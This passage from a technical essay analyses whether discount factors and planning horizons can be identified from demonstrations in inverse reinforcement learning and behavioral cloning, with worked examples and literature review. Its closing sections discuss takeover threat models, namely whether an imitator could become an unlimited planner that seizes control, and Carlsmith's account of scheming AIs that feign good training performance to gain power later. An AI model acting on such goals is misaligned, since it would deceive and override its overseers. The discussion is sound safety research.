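Here f is the payoff, λ is the size of the bonus for randomness, T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Counting unknowns explains the result. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown payoffs. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k−1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state, and an unknown γ would add one more.

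The formula also gives a short proof that choices don't reveal γ. If λ = 1 and v = 0 in every state, the payoff for each action is the logarithm of its observed probability, and γ drops out. With these payoffs, the future is worth zero from every state once the bonus is included, so how the demonstrator weights it doesn't matter. A demonstrator with γ = 0, one with γ = 0.99, one with a deadline and one with a three-step planning horizon would all make the same choices.

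In the two-state example, these payoffs are −0.69 for each action in state 1, and −1.61 for staying and −0.22 for switching in state 2. Adding 0.69 to all of them changes no choices and makes them easier to compare with the earlier ones. Both actions then have a payoff of 0 in state 1, while in state 2 the payoff is −0.92 for staying and 0.47 for switching. This second explanation for γ = 0.9 is very different from the first, in which switching out of state 1 had a payoff of −8.25, because it doesn't set the payoff for staying to zero in both states. Abbring and Daljord warn that setting the reference payoff to zero can change what the model predicts in new conditions, even though it looks harmless because no choice data can contradict it.

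Setting payoffs equal to log-probabilities only redescribes the policy. However, Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect use payoffs very close to these, because they give every state the same value. Using such a method implicitly assumes that the demonstrator ignores the future.

Different discount factors can also explain the same choices in tasks of fixed length if payoffs can depend on the step. The demonstrator with ten steps invests for seven and then consumes for three. Someone with γ = 0 and no deadline in mind would make the same choices if they enjoyed investing in steps 1 to 7 and consuming in steps 8 to 10.

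### Assuming a slightly wrong discount factor

Analysts often assume a value of γ and hope that a small error does little harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this is not guaranteed in general. The paper measures the error in the inferred payoffs on a scale from 0, when the true and inferred payoffs rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the assumed γ differs from the true one at all, no bound on this error below 0.5 holds for every possible set of payoffs. The result applies to the three standard models of how behavior depends on payoffs, and to any environment where actions affect what happens next.

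The paper's example uses an environment with three states, where the agent either goes straight to the end or makes a stop on the way. Going straight gives a reward of 1, and the demonstrator has γ = 0.9. If the detour gives no reward at either step, the demonstrator goes straight. If the detour instead gives a reward of −180 at the first step and 200 at the second, the demonstrator still values it at −180 + 0.9 × 200 = 0 and behaves identically. But with these rewards, a planner with γ = 0.91 would value the detour at 2 and take it.

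An analyst who infers the second set of payoffs and plans with γ = 0.91 therefore gets the demonstrator's choice wrong. An analyst who assumes 0.91 while inferring the payoffs has the same problem, because gains and losses that cancel at 0.91 don't cancel at 0.9.

This worst case requires payoffs that are very large compared with the difference in value between the options. An error of 0.01 in γ changes the detour's value by one hundredth of the later payoff, so the later payoff must exceed 100 to reverse a preference worth 1. Ruling out payoffs above 10 in this environment would therefore rule out the reversal. The theorem shows that data alone provide no protection against such reversals, but reasonable limits on the payoffs may provide a lot.

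Changes in the environment's dynamics cause similar problems. In another example from Skalse and Abate, an agent walks on a slippery grid, where a move to the right takes it right, up and to the right, or down and to the right with equal probability. One set of payoffs might give 1 for each of these outcomes. Another might give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. If moves to the left have the opposite payoffs and straight moves up or down pay nothing, both sets produce the same behavior. On a dry grid, where a move to the right always lands directly to the right, the agent goes right under the first set and left under the second.

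### Hyperbolic discounting and fixed horizons

People often don't discount by a constant factor. Hyperbolic discounting, where a payoff t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, fits experimental results better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the analysis to this case and any other pattern of weights, including a planning horizon.

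With k = 1, hyperbolic discounting divides the value of an outcome t steps away by 1 + t. In one example, a person can buy a gym membership for 1, exercise one step later (worth −16), and get a benefit worth 30 the step after that. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. After buying, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home.

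This person's behavior depends on how they handle the conflict. If they stick to their original plan, they buy and exercise. If they don't foresee that they will change their mind, they buy and go home. If they do foresee it, they never buy. An analyst who knows the payoffs and the weights still needs to know which of these people made the recordings.

Ordinary discounting can explain two of these behaviors without changing the payoffs. A person with a constant γ above about 0.59 buys a membership and exercises, while someone with a γ below about 0.53 doesn't buy one and wouldn't exercise even with it. No constant γ explains buying a membership and then going home, because with these payoffs that only loses 1. But a person who enjoys owning a membership card would do it, so an analyst who doesn't know the payoffs can't rule out ordinary discounting for this behavior either.

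Skalse and Abate prove that the payoffs inferred from a demonstrator who discounts the future one way don't determine what an agent who discounts it another way would do. This holds in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, provided the two agents give different weights to a payoff one step away relative to an immediate one. The result doesn't cover a demonstrator with a horizon of two or more steps and a planner with no limit, because both give that payoff full weight. For them, a weaker result applies. If the environment can last longer than the horizon, the problem occurs in at least some environments.

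Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two branches that each pay out over three steps, with no further choices along the way, and that it looks only two steps ahead. The third payoff on each branch never affects its choice, so the recordings would be the same whether that payoff was a gain of 1,000 or a loss of 1,000. A planner without this limit would base its choice almost entirely on that payoff. Krueger's example assumes that the model learns the demonstrator's aims and drops the limit, but in a case like this the recordings don't show the demonstrator's aims beyond the limit. They might if the same outcome occurred within two steps of some other choice.

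### Same fit, different predictions

Behavioral cloning still fits its data just as well. Rawat and Rust point out that learning a decision rule from states and actions does not require assuming that the actions are optimal. In the two-state example, the clone needs to learn only that the demonstrator switches half the time in state 1 and 80 percent of the time in state 2.

The explanations behind those numbers predict different choices when conditions change. Suppose the switch in state 1 jams, and the demonstrator knows it will stay there whichever action it takes. Both actions then lead to the same future, so only their immediate payoffs matter. Or suppose the demonstrator gets a separate offer to give up 2 units now for 4 units five steps later, with random tastes of the same kind as before.

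| Explanation | Switches in state 1, in the recordings | Switches in state 1 after the jam | Accepts the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0, staying pays 0 | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| γ = 0.5, staying pays 0 | 50% | 29% | 13% |
| γ = 0.9, staying pays 0 | 50% | 0.03% | 59% |
| γ = 0.9, staying in state 2 costs 0.92 | 50% | 50% | 59% |

The last two rows have the same γ, but their predictions about the jam differ by a factor of about 1,900. The first and last rows match in their predictions about the jam but differ in those about the offer. Knowing γ would determine the prediction about the offer, but not the one about the jam.

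If the clone's input doesn't show that the switch has jammed, the clone keeps switching half the time. This matches what the demonstrator would do if the first or last explanation is correct, but it is badly wrong if the third is. If the input does show the jam, any response is consistent with the recordings.

Economists face this problem when they predict the effects of new policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. Because the tax had rarely changed, a model that only summarized past behavior couldn't predict the effect of cutting it. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated people's preferences and used them to simulate lower taxes. A summary of behavior can be enough when past policies varied widely, and a clone can be enough when its demonstrations include many different delays and dynamics.

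If a clone does plan internally, the learning algorithm might favor a simple combination of payoffs and discounting. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a preference for simplicity does not rule out all degenerate combinations.

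## Data and assumptions that do identify a discount factor

Choices alone fit every discount factor because the analyst can always adjust the payoffs to match. Knowing something about the payoffs limits those adjustments. In the two-state example, every γ implies a different payoff for leaving state 1, so an analyst who knows this payoff is −0.92 can conclude that γ is 0.5. Analysts rarely know a payoff exactly, but they may know that two payoffs are equal or which is larger, or they may have recordings of several demonstrators who want the same thing. The economists' methods below still need a known distribution of random tastes, and most assume that the demonstrator discounts by a constant factor.

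### Equal payoffs now, different futures

In the American drug insurance plans that Finkelstein and colleagues studied in 2015, patients paid 25 percent of the cost of their prescriptions until their total spending for the year reached $2,510, then the full cost until total spending reached $5,726. Late in the year, a prescription costs the same today for a patient who has spent $1,000 and for one who has spent $2,400, but it leaves the second patient closer to paying full price. Patients who ignore the future buy equally often at both levels of spending, while patients who look ahead cut back as they approach $2,510.

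Abbring and Daljord use this case to illustrate an exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that a payoff is the same in two situations that lead to different futures. If action a has the same payoff in states x₁ and x₂, subtracting one state's equation from the other's removes the payoffs entirely:

ln(p_a(x₁)/p_r(x₁)) − ln(p_a(x₂)/p_r(x₂)) = γD(I − γQ_r)⁻¹m,

where D = Q_a(x₁) − Q_r(x₁) − Q_a(x₂) + Q_r(x₂), and Q_a(x) is the row of Q_a for state x. The left-hand side measures how differently the demonstrator behaves in the two states. The right-hand side is the difference that a demonstrator with discount factor γ would show. Apart from γ, everything in the equation comes from the data.

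The right-hand side can rise and then fall as γ increases, so more than one γ may solve the equation. In an example with three states and two actions, Abbring and Daljord find that γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 both fit, which correspond to effective horizons of 1.5 and 20 steps. Both fit because the possible futures differ more in value at γ = 0.34, which offsets the smaller weight the demonstrator puts on the future.

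They prove that only finitely many discount factors can fit the data once the analyst excludes values very close to 1. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, give a sharper limit by showing that the number that fit is at most one less than the number of states. The three-state example with solutions 0.34 and 0.95 therefore has the maximum of two.

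The best choice must also depend on future payoffs. If a firm can enter and leave a market for free, its best choice depends only on today's profit, so its decisions contain no information about γ, however much market conditions vary.

### Fresh starts and known endings

In some problems, an exclusion restriction leaves only one possible value of the discount factor γ. Harold Zurcher's bus engine replacements are an example, because a bus with a new engine has the same future whatever its mileage was before the replacement. This makes the right-hand side of the equation linear in γ.

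Suppose there are three mileage levels. Running a bus moves it up one level until it reaches the highest, where it stays, and replacing the engine returns it to the lowest. The manager replaces the engine 10 percent of the time at low mileage, 20 percent at medium and 50 percent at high. If running a bus costs the same at low and medium mileage, a manager who ignored the future would replace engines equally often at both. This manager replaces more at medium mileage, where another period of running leads to high mileage. The equation becomes

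ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.8/0.2) = γ(ln(1/0.2) − ln(1/0.5)),

or 0.811 = 0.916γ, so γ = 0.885.

If the manager replaced only 8 percent of engines at low mileage, γ would have to be 1.15 under this assumption, and the analyst would know that something in the model was wrong. But many false assumptions give a γ between 0 and 1, so the analyst would not notice the error. Abbring and Daljord call the assumption of equal running costs questionable for real buses, since the two mileages would have to lie on a flat part of the cost curve.

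A known last step can also determine γ. In the last step there is no future to consider, so choices reveal payoffs directly. If the payoffs are the same one step earlier, any change in behavior between the two steps comes from how the demonstrator weighs future payoffs.

For example, suppose the demonstrator in the two-state problem has a last step, where it switches 50 percent of the time in state 1 and 80 percent in state 2. If staying has a payoff of 0, the payoff for switching must be 0 in state 1 and 1.39 in state 2. One step earlier, leaving state 1 has the added benefit of putting the demonstrator in state 2 for the last step. A demonstrator with γ = 0 still leaves 50 percent of the time, but the rate rises to 61 percent with γ = 0.5 and 70 percent with γ = 0.9. Identifying γ this way requires recordings that include the ending, a demonstrator who knew it was coming, and payoffs that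 didn't change.

### Payoffs with a known shape

An analyst who doesn't know that two payoffs are equal may still know something about how payoffs vary. Profit from a crop should not fall when its price rises, and each additional unit of a good may add less than the one before. Hao and colleagues show how to use such shape restrictions. For each γ, the analyst computes the payoffs that would explain the choices and rejects that γ if those payoffs violate the restriction. Because these restrictions are inequalities, they usually leave intervals of γ rather than the few isolated values that equalities usually leave.

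How much such an assumption helps identify γ depends on the data. In the original two-state example, which has no last step, switching is more valuable in state 2 than in state 1 for every γ. Assuming this ordering therefore doesn't narrow down γ, and the opposite assumption is inconsistent with every γ.

In a simulated market-entry problem with a true γ of 0.95, the inequalities that Hao and colleagues impose narrow γ to between 0.939 and 0.972. In another, they drop the convention that one action has a payoff of zero. The analyst knows the firm's operating profit but not its fixed costs, its entry costs or what it gets for its equipment when it leaves. If the analyst assumes only that these three don't depend on demand, the data determine γ but not all of the payoffs. These calculations use exact choice probabilities, so they describe what unlimited data would reveal.

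### Corn and soybeans in Iowa

Hao and colleagues also apply their method to farmland in Story County, Iowa. Planting corn two years in a row brings in revenue now but depletes the soil, while planting soybeans adds nitrogen that helps the next crop. The choice therefore depends partly on how much a farmer values next year's revenue.

The data come from satellite maps that assign a crop to each 30-meter square of land. The sample has 583,390 squares that grew corn or soybeans in every year from 2010 to 2023, and the model covers choices from 2012 onward. One farmer's decision covers many squares, so there are far fewer independent decisions than squares. Hao and colleagues sort the squares into three types. "Rotators", about half of the sample, grow corn after corn only 2 to 5 percent of the time. The rate is about 40 percent for "partial rotators", a third of the sample, and 66 to 83 percent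 for "corn-heavy" squares.

The key assumption is that the payoff from planting corn after corn does not fall as corn becomes more profitable relative to soybeans. For partial rotators, this payoff equals the log-odds of planting corn after corn plus γ times the expected loss next year. The loss is how much less the field will be worth after corn than after soybeans. The losses below follow from the published probabilities, which the paper rounds to three decimals.

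| Profitability of corn | Plants corn after corn | Log-odds | Expected loss next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38.5% | −0.468 | 3.773 |
| Medium | 43.1% | −0.278 | 3.552 |
| High | 41.6% | −0.339 | 3.637 |

From low to medium profitability, the log-odds rise by 0.191 but the loss shrinks by 0.222, so a γ above 0.86 would make the payoff fall, violating the assumption. From medium to high, the log-odds fall by 0.061 and the loss grows by 0.085, so γ must be at least 0.72 to keep the payoff from falling. With unrounded probabilities, Hao and colleagues get an identified set of 0.681 to 0.848 per year. This corresponds to an effective horizon of about 3 to 7 years and is below the 0.9 to 0.99 that most economic studies assume.

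These bounds are fragile. Rounding alone moves the lower one from 0.68 to 0.72. The main estimate applies a standard small-sample correction to the probabilities of moving between profitability levels, which come from only 16 year-to-year changes. Without the correction, the set is 0.459 to 0.629, which doesn't overlap with the main result. Two other ways of sorting the squares give 0 to 0.954 and 0 to 0.771. None of these ranges includes a margin for sampling error.

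No γ satisfies the assumption for rotators, which Hao and colleagues take as a failure of the assumption for that type, not as evidence about patience. They report no set of γ values for corn-heavy fields, where corn follows soybeans so reliably that the calculation breaks down. The study shows that a modest assumption can bound γ from both sides, but it is weak evidence about how patient these farmers are.

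### Present bias

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) extends exclusion restrictions to people who put extra weight on the present. In its model, an immediate payoff has weight 1 and a payoff t steps away has weight bγᵗ, where b is between 0 and 1 and a lower b means a stronger bias. The demonstrator knows about the bias and plans around it, like someone who never buys a gym membership because they foresee that they won't exercise.

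With two unknowns, b and γ, the analyst needs at least two exclusion restrictions. Except in degenerate cases, these leave finitely many pairs of b and γ. In practice, b and γ are very hard to tell apart. A demonstrator who compares today with tomorrow uses only the product bγ, so separating them requires at least three periods of data.

Abbring and colleagues simulated a three-period problem with b = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. Given exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both numbers. They then drew 100 datasets of a million simulated people each. The estimates of the product bγ stayed close to 0.4, but the separate estimates of b and γ spread out along the curve bγ = 0.4. When they fitted ordinary discounting to data from the same model, they got a discount factor of 0.40.

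How the product bγ splits between b and γ greatly affects the weight on distant payoffs. With b = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, a payoff ten steps away has a weight of 0.0008. Swapping the two values keeps the product at 0.4 but raises the weight to 0.054, nearly 70 times as large.

Abbring and colleagues report the same difficulty with household purchases of margarine, even though the data provide thousands of exclusion restrictions. For example, a rival brand's price helps predict future prices but doesn't change what a household gets from the brand it buys today. An earlier analysis of the same purchases assumed ordinary discounting and estimated a γ of 0.41 per week, which would make a payoff four weeks away worth 3 percent of the same payoff today. If these households are present-biased, that estimate may be closer to bγ than to γ, in which case it would poorly predict how they value payoffs months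 away.

One suggested approach is to look for preference reversals. Many people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow but would rather have two apples in a year and a day than one in a year. Discounting at a constant rate can't explain both choices if an apple is worth the same on every date. People who pay to restrict their own future options provide similar evidence.

### Several demonstrators with the same payoffs

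Cao and colleagues proved that the policies of two demonstrators can reveal their payoffs if the demonstrators have the same payoffs but different discount factors, and the analyst knows both factors. A single policy leaves one free number in the payoffs for every state. But if the environment's dynamics are varied enough, only one set of payoffs explains both policies, apart from a constant added to all of them.

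If the factors are unknown, two demonstrators may not be enough. Take the demonstrator who switches 50 percent of the time in state 1 and 80 percent in state 2, and call it A. Demonstrator B has the same payoffs, including 0 for staying, and switches 29 percent of the time in state 1 and 91 percent in state 2. Many pairs of discount factors explain both of them perfectly:

| B's γ | A's γ | Shared payoff for leaving state 1 |
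|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | −2.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | −19.5 |

Knowing either factor would determine the other one and the payoffs. Without that, the recordings show only that A is more patient than B.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study this problem with any number of demonstrators in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, where "planning horizons" means discount factors. They assume that a payoff depends only on the state the demonstrator reaches, which already rules out many explanations. For any proposed set of discount factors, they write the conditions that the payoffs must meet as a system of linear equations, Φx = b. The vector x contains the shared payoffs and each demonstrator's value for each state, Φ depends on the dynamics and the proposed factors, and b contains the logarithms of the action probabilities.

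Their rank condition compares the number of independent columns in Φ before and after adding b as a column. If the number goes up, no payoffs fit and the analyst can reject the proposed discount factors. If it stays the same and is one less than the number of unknowns, exactly one set of payoffs fits, up to a constant. Each new demonstrator adds one equation per state-action pair but only one unknown per state, so wrong factors should get harder to fit.

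Yao and colleagues checked this in three small simulated tasks, trying discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three demonstrators, only the true factors fit the demonstrations in every task. With two demonstrators in the simplest task, every pair of factors they tried fit, each with different payoffs. About 40 percent of those payoffs transferred poorly to new tasks.

Counting equations can be misleading, however, because some may repeat information in others. In the two-state problem above, a third demonstrator would add one useful equation but also one new unknown factor, so the ambiguity would remain. The test also requires exact action probabilities. If these are estimated from finite recordings, even the true factors usually won't fit exactly, so an analyst has to allow some error, which lets more sets of factors pass.

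Yao and colleagues also developed two algorithms that search for discount factors and payoffs together. An outer search proposes the factors, and an inner step looks for payoffs that explain every demonstrator's actions. The first algorithm, MPLP-IRL, is for demonstrators that always take their best action. In the states where the demonstrators can be told apart, it chooses payoffs that make the demonstrated actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. A simpler version sometimes gave several demonstrators the same factor. MPLP-IRL recovered the order of the factors in all three tasks but not their values, which is expected when a range of factors leads to the same actions.

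The second algorithm, MPMCE-IRL, is for demonstrators that act partly at random. It searches for payoffs under which a planner would visit each state as often as each demonstrator does. With enough demonstrators, it can in principle recover the true discount factors, but in practice it accepts approximate matches, so it allows more solutions than the rank condition would.

### What a cloning dataset could contain

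People collecting demonstrations for behavioral cloning could include much of this variation. They could record episodes with different time limits, show the demonstrator a countdown and keep the final steps. They could also change the delay before a reward while leaving the immediate payoffs alone, or have several people do the same task and label each demonstration with the person who gave it. Equations based on choice frequencies don't apply to a scripted controller that never acts at random, but varying delays and rewards can still show where its choices change.

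Existing datasets may lack the labels needed to use this variation. If recordings from A and B are mixed in equal parts without names, the combined rate of leaving state 1 is 39 percent, which matches neither demonstrator's rate. Similarly, a single type of field couldn't explain the Iowa data, so Hao and colleagues had to infer the types from each square's history.

The assumptions about payoffs, however, aren't in the recordings. Nothing in the replacement data shows that running a bus costs the same at low and medium mileage. Behavioral cloning doesn't assume this or anything else about payoffs.

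Suppose the company announces that it will scrap the whole fleet after today. An analyst who assumes equal running costs, and so infers γ = 0.885, predicts that the manager will replace only 6 percent of engines at medium mileage, because a new engine now has no future use. An analyst who assumes γ = 0 predicts that the manager will keep replacing 20 percent. As with the jammed switch, the clone's training data are consistent with both.

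## Does a preference for simple explanations remove the demonstrator's limits?

When planners with and without a limit fit the recordings equally well, the learning algorithm determines which one the clone will resemble. Krueger assumed an algorithm with a reasonable preference for simple explanations. Describing a limited planner requires describing the unlimited planner and then adding the limit, so this preference could favor leaving the limit out.

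### From a table to a planner without limits

Suppose a demonstrator can take 1 unit now or wait d steps for R units, where R and d are whole numbers from 1 to 100. A table of the demonstrator's answers to all 10,000 possible offers takes 10,000 bits. If the demonstrator discounts by a factor of γ per step, the rule "wait if Rγᵈ is above 1" gives the same answers. As γ rises, the answer to each offer changes at most once, so there are at most 10,001 different sets of answers, and 14 bits are enough to specify the right one. A flexible model biased toward short descriptions should therefore learn something like planning instead of a table.

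Removing γ shortens the rule further, to "wait if R is above 1", which describes a demonstrator with no limit and saves up to 14 bits. The rule for a demonstrator with a planning horizon also needs the condition "and d is at most H", and specifying the value of H takes 7 bits.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* mentions the omission of the demonstrator's limit only as an example of what a model might get wrong. In a later online discussion with Cohen, Krueger explained why he expected this kind of error. He worried that a model would learn to plan better than a human, because he thought such planning was presumably simpler than human planning by most reasonable standards.

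Dropping a limit doesn't always make a planner simpler. In the stopping problem where the payoff rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, an agent without a limit has no best plan, because stopping one step later always gives a higher payoff. If payoffs continue forever, their undiscounted total can be infinite for every option, so the planner can't compare them. In such cases an unlimited planner needs an extra rule, which adds back some of the complexity that dropping the limit removed.

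### Cohen's reply and Krueger's answer

Cohen responded that a Bayesian imitator's hypotheses can include, for every goal, that the human is a very powerful planner pursuing it. For most goals, such a planner would take over the world or do something similarly drastic. The human in the recordings doesn't, so the data rule out all of these hypotheses almost immediately. A human-like planner with a slightly wrong goal might remain plausible for a while, but Cohen didn't see how a dangerously powerful planner could.

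Krueger thought this was a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was, because he was thinking of a neural network. He suggested that networks often learn by suddenly finding a pattern that explains much of the data, while memorizing the cases that don't fit it. A network might learn to plan in this way, and only later learn that the human's planning is bounded and relies on heuristics. In between, it would plan without the human's limits.

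Cohen's argument works against planners that would have acted differently in the recorded situations. But a planner without a time limit may have no way to take over anything if it has the same knowledge and options as the demonstrator. Asked to choose between two suppliers of printer paper, it may well pick the one the demonstrator picked. In that case, we can't infer that the demonstrator's planning has a limit from the fact that the demonstrator never took over the world.

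### How many choices it takes to learn a limit

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe learning as a search for the shortest total description of the data. The total includes the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to describe the data with the model's help. A recorded action to which the model gave probability p adds −log₂ p bits. Over N choices, the expected total is

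bits for the model + N × (average KL divergence from the demonstrator) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every model. A more complex model is worth its extra bits once it saves more than that on the data.

Suppose that describing the limit takes 10 extra bits, which gives the unlimited planner prior odds of 1,024 to 1. If a refusal has probability 0.95 under the limited planner and 0.05 under the unlimited planner, each recorded refusal favors the limited planner by log₂(0.95/0.05) ≈ 4.25 bits. Three refusals outweigh the 10 bits and leave the limited planner ahead by almost 7 to 1.

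With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each refusal saves only 0.585 bits under the limited planner, and each acceptance adds 0.585 bits. If the demonstrator refuses 60 percent of the time, the average saving is 0.117 bits per choice, so it takes about 86 choices to offset the extra bits needed to describe the limited planner. A run of 18 refusals would also be enough, but the chance of this demonstrator refusing 18 times in a row is only about one in 10,000.

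| Chance of refusing, with and without the limit | Bits saved by each refusal | Average bits saved per choice | Choices needed to repay 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 4.25 | 3.82 | 3 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.585 | 0.117 | 86 |
| 95% and 95% | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

The limit doesn't affect the choices described in the last row. If these make up most of the recordings, the model needs many more recordings to learn the limit. When only one choice in 10,000 is of the kind in the first row, the model needs about 26,000 recorded choices on average.

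The 10 bits are an assumption, and a rough description of the limit can take fewer. For the demonstrator who waits 3 steps for 2 units but refuses to wait 10, any γ between 0.794 and 0.933 fits. Specifying a range that wide takes only about 3 bits. The extra bits for a more precise value are useful only if other choices depend on it.

A model could also use those bits to describe something other than a limit. Suppose the demonstrator has no limit but dislikes waiting, with a penalty of 0.15 units per step. Waiting 3 steps for 2 units is then worth 1.55, and waiting 10 steps for the same 2 units is worth 0.5, so it also accepts the first offer and refuses the second. The waiting penalty takes about as many bits to describe as a discount factor. A demonstrator with this penalty would wait 20 steps for 100 units, while one with a six-step horizon would not. As in the earlier examples where different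 payoffs explain the same choices, a preference for simplicity helps only if one explanation is clearly shorter.

### Cohen and Hutter's objections

Cohen and Hutter (2025) reconstruct Krueger's argument as follows. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would". An imitator will therefore probably model some of the human actions it observes as optimal, because that is the simplest description of them. When asked to act in a similar context, it will then accomplish X optimally, which typically involves taking control of humanity to ensure X. Cohen and Hutter dispute both that the imitator would model any human actions this way and that it would act optimally if it did.

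They point out that an imitator has to explain its whole dataset. Even if every recorded action in some context were optimal, it would be cumbersome to assume that people act like people in most contexts and like perfect optimizers in a few. This is a good objection if the limit affects choices anywhere in the data. Suppose a manager's purchases never reveal a planning horizon, but the same manager's budget decisions do. If describing the horizon saves more bits on the budget decisions than it uses, applying it to purchases as well takes no extra bits, while making an exception for purchases would. But if no decision in the data reveals the horizon, the model that treats every context alike has no horizon, so the preference for uniformity supports Krueger.

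Cohen and Hutter doubt that anyone could put together a dataset made up entirely of optimal human actions, since people generally can't recognize which actions are optimal. But a limit can go unnoticed even when the actions are suboptimal, as long as the same demonstrator, with the same knowledge and bad habits, would choose the same actions without the limit. This could easily happen by accident, for instance if every recorded task ends within the demonstrator's horizon. An experimenter can also arrange it by recording a controller that looks ten steps ahead in tasks of eight steps.

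They also argue that no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world just to be sure of succeeding. Even very thorough human efforts, like manufacturing ever smaller chips, are easy to distinguish from that. They think Krueger's argument uses "competence" to mean ordinary good work in the training data but world domination when the imitator acts. This objection is strongest for models trained on broad records of human life, which probably contain many choices that an unlimited planner would make differently, such as retiring, spending money that could be invested, and abandoning projects that would pay off after death. A dataset of short warehouse tasks may contain no such choices.

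Finally, Cohen and Hutter consider a version of the argument that they don't attribute to Krueger, in which a messy system confuses the correct explanation with a similar one. They answer that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so if a small change would improve the fit, an advanced algorithm will probably make it. This answer works for binding limits, but adding a limit that isn't binding doesn't improve the fit. A parameter that affects none of the predictions on the training data has a gradient of zero, so fitting the data leaves it unchanged, though something else, such as a penalty on large weights, may change it.

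For the same reason, in the theorem by Cohen and colleagues, past data can't rule out a program that switches to new behavior after an unprecedented event. That program is longer than the original, so it starts with a lower prior probability. But when the demonstrator's limit never affects the observed behavior, the unlimited planner is the shorter program. In the 10-bit example, it would stay favored by 1,024 to 1 however much data of the same kind the imitator saw.

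### Simplicity does not separate a planner from its goals

So far, the calculation has compared planners that share the same payoffs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a preference for simple explanations could identify both a person's payoffs and their planning method. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R gives the payoffs and the planner p is any rule that turns payoffs into a policy. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. Because p can be any such rule, however irrational, every R forms a compatible pair with some p.

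The simplest planner-reward pair compatible with the demonstrator's policy π may not be the true one. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that three degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be, with simplicity measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any compatible pair (p, R) already contains a description of π, because a short program can apply the planner p to the reward R. A short program can also turn π into each degenerate pair, so the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. This holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

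The three pairs are below. The last column gives the result of handing their payoffs to an ordinary planner without limits.

| Planner | Payoffs | An unlimited planner with these payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores payoffs and follows π | 0 for every action | could do anything, since all actions tie |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate payoff | 1 for the action in π, 0 for others | follows π |
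| Takes the action with the lowest immediate payoff | −1 for the action in π, 0 for others | never takes an action that π would take |

A similar result applies to the pair of planner and payoffs that people would consider reasonable. Reversing the sign of every payoff and having the planner minimize instead of maximize gives a pair that explains the behavior equally well and is about as complex. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter her opponent and expect to lose.

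They also argue, without proving it, that a reasonable description of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. For instance, it has to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

This does not imply that a clone will lose its demonstrator's limits. The theorem assumes that the whole policy is known, including what the person would do in situations that never occurred. Every compatible pair therefore produces that same policy, and a clone built from any of them would behave exactly like the person. Krueger is concerned that the recordings cover only part of the policy, and that the clone might behave differently from the person in situations they don't cover.

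The theorem is also compatible with Krueger's premise that planning is simpler than a lookup table. The shortest description of π may itself involve planning, in which case the degenerate pairs contain that planning too. But the theorem undermines any attempt to extract a clone's payoffs and pursue them with a better planner, at least if simplicity is the only guide to the payoffs. As the table shows, the result could range from a perfect copy of the person to an agent that does the opposite of what the person would do.

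### Goals that extend beyond training

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. An AI that does this usually needs goals that extend beyond the training episode. Carlsmith defines the episode as the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about results. His discussion is mainly about training with rewards, but some of it applies to cloning.

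One argument for expecting goals that extend beyond the episode is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a math problem may still care afterward whether the problem gets solved. A model that learns to collect gold coins could learn the goal of getting coins in this episode or of getting coins over all time. Both goals perform equally well if training offers few chances to give up coins in this episode for more coins in later ones.

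However, training doesn't directly reward a model for caring about later outcomes, and it penalizes the model when caring about them lowers its reward. Suppose a model has five minutes to work on a problem and spends them writing a passionate letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The model gets a low reward, and training makes such letters less likely. Developers can add to this pressure by offering the model chances to give up present coins for future ones and penalizing it for accepting. In behavioral cloning, the counterpart would be to record the demonstrator choosing between present and future coins.

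Cloning penalizes any departure from the demonstrator's actions, even one that would earn more reward. In that respect it restricts the model more tightly than training with rewards. But if the demonstrator cares about the distant future, cloning will reinforce the resulting actions.

Carlsmith also points out that a model might measure time in units such as keystrokes instead of hours or days. If it learns to finish a task within 100 keystrokes, it's unclear how that would translate into calendar time. He thinks this makes goals beyond the episode more likely. A clone's horizon could turn out either shorter or longer than the demonstrator's. Suppose a manager makes one decision a day and plans 90 days ahead, and the clone learns a horizon of 90 decisions. That horizon is an hour and a half if the clone decides once a minute, and seven and a half years if it decides once a month.

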